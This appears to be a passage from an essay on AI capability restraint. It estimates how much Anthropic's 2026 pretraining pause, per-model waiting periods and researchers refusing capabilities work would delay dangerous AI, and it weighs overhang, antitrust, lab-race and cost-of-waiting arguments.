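Companies can hold back as well as individuals, as Anthropic did in November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he might extend the delay if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

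The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, added the delay to its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay pushed back dangerous capabilities in the model by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Six weeks of waiting causes a delay of about two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the wait, mainly because Anthropic delayed a training run without stopping its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks testing better methods with the models they already have, and a run that starts in January can use whatever they find. Anthropic mostly loses some weeks of help from a stronger model, and its existing models can do much of the same work. Other labs can also carry on.

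A rule that applies to every new model does more, because the delays add up. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland gives these median estimates, which assume that the waiting periods continue while AI takes over AI research:

| Kind of restraint | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
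| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. It attributes the modest delay to researchers carrying on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. All these figures depend on one model of how AI speeds up its own development, so they don't independently support each other.

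Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, because a company can lose much of its lead over its rivals while the field as a whole loses two or three days.

The earlier four-day estimate roughly implies that five to eight average researchers in a field of 1,000 would have to leave permanently, without being replaced, to delay dangerous AI by two to three days. If the field partly catches up by finding the easy ideas it missed, 24 to 36 would have to leave. So a joint refusal by a few dozen capabilities researchers might have as much effect as Anthropic's delay, if they stayed out and the labs did not replace them.

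Moving staff could matter more than the date of one training run. Axios reports that Anthropic, during its earlier, partial pause, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave its pretraining researchers security and safeguard work. One reader of the November announcement noted that the company was again moving researchers from capabilities to safety. As long as they stay there, the effect is the same as if many people had left capabilities work, without anyone having to resign.

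### The antitrust problem

Companies that hold back together face a legal risk that a single company does not. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

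Public statements of support are weaker evidence of a conspiracy than a signed agreement would be, and the suit may fail. But the suit could make lawyers more cautious about what executives say to one another, and the executives already had commercial reasons not to slow down. When Anthropic called for the industry to adopt a mechanism for coordinated pacing, it specified that the mechanism should be "lawful".

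American antitrust law treats employees who agree among themselves about their own labour much more leniently than competing companies that agree to limit what they produce. Labour law protects employees less clearly when they object to what their employer builds than when they object to their pay or conditions, so a lab might be able to fire people for striking over capabilities work. Graduates who haven't yet accepted a job can't be fired, and could promise one another to turn down capabilities work at every lab.

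## If capabilities work slows, does the danger fall?

Suppose enough people follow the graduate's example to delay dangerous AI by four days. The delay makes the world safer only if somebody uses the time well and a less careful developer doesn't take the lead in the meantime.

### What people could do with more time

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, sets out the basic case in a 2026 essay on what he calls capability restraint. Developers need to learn how to control each generation of AI before they build the next. If they run out of time at any stage, they build something they can't control. Human safety researchers are few and slow, so Carlsmith wants AI to do much of the safety research, but AI would need time for it too. He criticizes opponents of restraint who admit that humanity might have to slow down to survive but still refuse to.

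Testing and security also take time, and OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer partly to work on security. Legal safeguards take even longer. Carlsmith would make dangerous development illegal until a neutral body had certified that it was safe, based on evidence at least as detailed as regulators require for nuclear power or commercial flight. Somebody would have to write those standards and hire people who could judge the evidence.

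Nobody has measured how much risk a year of delay removes. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's view that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong. Amodei's proposed waiting periods would gain far less time than that. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, even if AI sped up the safety research.

Suppose each year of delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, say from 20 percent to 19. The four-day delay would then lower it by 0.011 points, or about 1 in 9,000. If the graduate were an average researcher and nobody replaced her, her own refusal would lower it by about 1 in 100,000. That is a large effect for one career, but it depends entirely on the assumed one point a year.

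The people most afraid of AI may have the least reason to expect much from a short delay. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone alive is clever enough to align a superintelligence, and they want humanity to stop AI while it finds ways to make people more intelligent. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it relies on changing biological brains. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, four more days of today's safety research would achieve almost nothing, and refusing capabilities work would be useful mainly if it helped bring about a much longer halt.

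### When a month matters most

A delay gives people more time with the AI that exists at that point. If the whole field had paused capabilities work for a month in 2019, safety researchers would have had an extra month with GPT-2 but no extra time with any later model. A month's pause just before dangerous AI arrives would let them study systems much like the ones they need to control, and use those systems to help with the research. Christiano guessed in 2023 that most safety work at the time was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to a catastrophe.

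The difference is smaller for law, because a legislature needs months to pass a bill no matter what the latest model can do. But politicians are more likely to act once the danger is obvious.

Someone who stays out of capabilities work can't choose when the delay comes. In the four-day estimate, progress is a quarter of a percent slower for four years, so about one day of delay falls in each year. A company that is ahead of its rivals can wait until its systems become dangerous, then slow down and use the time for safety without falling behind. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead." If a late month of delay is worth ten times as much as an early one, a lab that halts for one month at the end does as much good as a field that loses ten months at the beginning.

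Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If he is right, each day of delay now is especially valuable, but people who withdraw today would have only months to slow anything down.

### Could the lost progress come back all at once?

The overhang objection is that restraint stores up progress for later. Suppose the largest training run uses four times as much computing power each year, and that a run 64 times as large as today's would produce dangerous AI. The table compares this with two cases in which developers hold their runs at today's size and then stop holding back at year 2. It shows the size of the largest run, with today's as 1:

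| | Today | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody holds back | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Developers hold back, but the supply of chips grows as before | 1 | 1 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Developers hold back, and the supply of chips only doubles each year until year 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

In the second row, two years of restraint don't delay dangerous AI. They also lead to a sixteenfold jump in model size, so nobody studies the model of size 4 that might have revealed a problem while it was still small. In the third row, chip makers build less because their customers are buying less, and dangerous AI arrives a year late, after a smaller jump.

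The harm from overhang comes from sudden progress, not from dangerous AI arriving earlier than it would have without the slowdown. The jump can't be larger than the progress that developers held back, so overhang is a serious objection to a two-year pause but a weak one to the graduate's refusal. If refusals put the field four days behind, the largest possible jump is four days of progress, which hardly anyone would notice. Catching up might erase the benefit of the refusals, but it is unlikely to leave people in more danger than before.

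Christiano's version of the objection was about money and attention as well as chips. He argued that if people underestimate language models, they invest little now and then rush in when they realise their mistake. He preferred that the first training run to produce transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion. If companies could raise at most $100 billion for a run, they could then quickly scale up only another tenfold, rather than a hundredfold.

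Christiano later estimated roughly that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring dangerous AI forward by only half a year, because it would still take time to build chips, train researchers and develop products. People would lose a year now and get half a year back later, which would break even if later time is worth twice as much. On this basis, he thought faster progress had probably been good for the world until around GPT-3, in 2020, and bad since then. So even in 2023 he was arguing only that capabilities work did less harm than it seemed to, not that people should do it to prevent an overhang.

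Critics at Conjecture, an AI safety company, replied that using up an overhang just means discovering capabilities sooner. Their example was chain-of-thought prompting, where a user gets better answers by having the model write out its reasoning. By their account, a small group of hobbyists knew the trick for a few years before the labs began training models to do it, and this gap slowed progress. Christiano doubted this. He thought the method caught on when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that any delay had almost no effect.

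The critics also argued that small early gains compound into large ones. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind, pointed out that this is wrong if progress is exponential, because a discovery that puts the field one month ahead today would still put it only one month ahead in ten years.

An OpenAI researcher who joined the discussion suggested that using up an overhang early would clearly be good if someone would almost certainly use it up anyway, and if doing so early didn't attract more money or teach the field anything that speeds up later work. ChatGPT fell far short of the second condition because it attracted so much investment.

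There is a little data on whether fast progress now means slow progress later. A researcher at AI Impacts, Grace's organisation, described preliminary, unpublished work on AI and other technologies in which large advances did not seem to affect the rate of progress afterwards. If that holds for AI, faster progress later would make up less than the half a year Christiano estimated, so a delay today would last longer than he thought.

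In *What just happened?*, Ngo criticizes how people used the overhang argument. Speeding up one input to AI is harmless only if another input stays scarce and limits progress later. But people in AI safety used overhangs to defend faster algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness of what AI could do, while others worked to get visas for AI researchers or considered starting a European AI project. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps" because the limiting factor was always whatever nobody in AI safety had yet decided to work on.

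Chips were the best remaining candidate for that limit. Ngo thinks this is also doubtful now that AI spending is so enormous. It accounted for 39 percent of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Many people in AI safety also take seriously the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself using existing chips. Ngo doesn't expect this, but says anyone who does can't also defend past capabilities work as a way to use up spare hardware.

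His history shows that people abused the argument, but it could still be true. Chips would pile up during a long pause if factories kept making them, and anyone planning one has to deal with that. This buildup is a poor reason for the graduate to take the job, though, because training larger models attracts money for more chips.

### If careful labs slow down most

In reply to Grace's essay, Shah also objected that efforts to slow AI are likely to fall hardest on developers who care about safety. Suppose public pressure leads to limits on computing power for companies that say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI). The limits would bind the companies with safety teams, while a company that dismissed the idea of AGI could avoid them by saying it was only making powerful tools.

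A request affects labs even more unevenly, because nobody has to follow it. Suppose 40 percent of researchers at a careful lab fear AI, compared with 5 percent at a careless one, and a request persuades a quarter of those who fear it to leave. The careful lab loses 10 percent of its researchers and the careless one just over 1 percent. If nobody replaces them, then under the assumptions behind the four-day estimate, the careful lab loses about eight days of its lead every year.

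A small change in which lab is likely to finish first can outweigh the benefit of delay. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if the careful lab builds dangerous AI first and 40 percent if the careless one does. Each percentage point that the careful lab loses from its chance of being first adds 0.2 points of risk. If each year of delay lowers the risk by one point, it would take 73 days of delay to make up for that. A campaign that delayed dangerous AI by four days would do net harm if it reduced the careful lab's chance of being first by more than about a twentieth of a point. But if both labs' AI would be equally dangerous, which lab finishes first doesn't affect the risk.

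Public rankings give some idea of how much of a lead there is to lose. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. It measures each open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Open-weight developers aren't all careless, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards.

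Other measures give a somewhat longer gap. Epoch AI puts it at an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions, which are harder for developers to train for. Raschka also notes that the labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they haven't released.

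The closed labs would have to progress about 25 percent more slowly than their pursuers to lose a 93-day lead within a year. Under the same assumptions as before, they would need to lose around three quarters of their researchers to slow down that much. No request to stay out of AI has had close to that effect. The pursuers would probably slow down too, since they copy much of what the leaders do. Displacement is more likely between the leading American labs, which are often less than 93 days apart.

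Chinese developers also have much less domestic hardware than their models' scores might suggest. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has the capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they expect the Chinese site to stay far behind until at least 2028. This compares only two sites, not national totals, but in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia and think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

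If the leader in AI stops, a rival with fewer chips can catch up by using better algorithms. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with 10 percent of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, one with 4 percent in about three, and one with 1 percent in about four and a half. These figures are for a complete halt by the leader while the rival's research continues at full speed. A few hundred resignations would reduce America's lead far less.

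Carlsmith worries about restraint that lets authoritarian countries catch up, and thinks people in AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would restart the research, but go only as fast as America needed to avoid losing.

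Work doesn't always move to a competitor when the leader gives it up. After regulation made new nuclear plants uneconomic in the United States, other countries kept building them, but mostly with reactor types developed before 1970. Careful people can also reduce the danger from a rival without being ahead of it. In one of Grace's simple models, a developer does best to put everything into safety even though its competitor is racing, because the competitor can use some of the results. A researcher who leaves a careful lab and publishes safety research that everyone can use may therefore do enough good to outweigh the harm from the lab's lost lead.

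### What waiting costs

If safe advanced AI could cure most diseases, people will die while they wait for it. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of the world's population. If superintelligence could prevent all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a four-day delay would result in about 660,000 deaths. Reducing the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.011 percentage points would save about 880,000 lives on average. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it would lose, but not by much.

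Bostrom made a more elaborate calculation of this kind in 2026 and concluded that slowing AI by a few years at most would usually be best for people alive today. According to Carlsmith, this holds even if the initial risk is 99 percent, because the result depends on how fast the risk falls. If a delay leaves the risk at 99 percent, more people die of other causes in the meantime and the rest are no safer. But Bostrom assumed that the average person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. Carlsmith thinks this is too high, because it would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number.

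The case for delay is much stronger if future generations count, because extinction would prevent all of their lives, while a short delay would only postpone AI's benefits. Carlsmith assumes that civilisation has about a 0.1 percent chance each year of being destroyed by something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic. Even if safe superintelligence removed that danger, a year's delay would be worthwhile as long as it lowered the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. He thinks the first few years of delay could easily do this, though perhaps not decades of it. He also criticises people who would keep delaying AI over a 1 percent risk without asking whether the risk was still falling.

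Delay would also have an economic cost. If advanced AI would add 10 percent to a world economy of around $120 trillion, a four-day delay would cost about $130 billion. But some of these benefits don't depend on more powerful general models. Grace thinks existing methods could do a lot for medicine, especially if developers concentrated on medical systems, and someone who refuses to train frontier models could build those systems instead. Carlsmith suspects that narrower AI would be a poorer substitute than its supporters hope.

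### When a small delay lowers the risk

These effects can be combined for the four-day delay. The table gives the change in the chance of an existential catastrophe in percentage points, so a minus sign means less danger. It uses Carlsmith's 0.1 percent a year for other dangers and keeps the assumption that a year of useful delay removes one point of risk from AI:

| What happens | Extra time for safety | Other dangers during the wait | Change in who leads | Total |
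|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labs slow equally and safety researchers use the time | −0.011 | +0.001 | 0 | −0.010 |
| The same, but just before dangerous AI, when time is worth ten times as much | −0.110 | +0.001 | 0 | −0.109 |
| The field catches up before dangerous AI arrives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous AI comes four days later, but nobody uses the time | 0 | +0.001 | 0 | +0.001 |
| Safety researchers use the time, but the careful lab's chance of being first falls by 0.1 points | −0.011 | +0.001 | +0.020 | +0.010 |

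The last row should worry people who discourage capabilities work, because such a small change in the race reverses the result. But the change could also go the other way. If the graduate's offer comes from the least careful lab near the front, refusing it slows AI and helps the more careful labs stay ahead. If it comes from the most careful lab, refusing it delays AI by a few hours at most, and she has to ask whether that lab would use its lead to slow down when it mattered.
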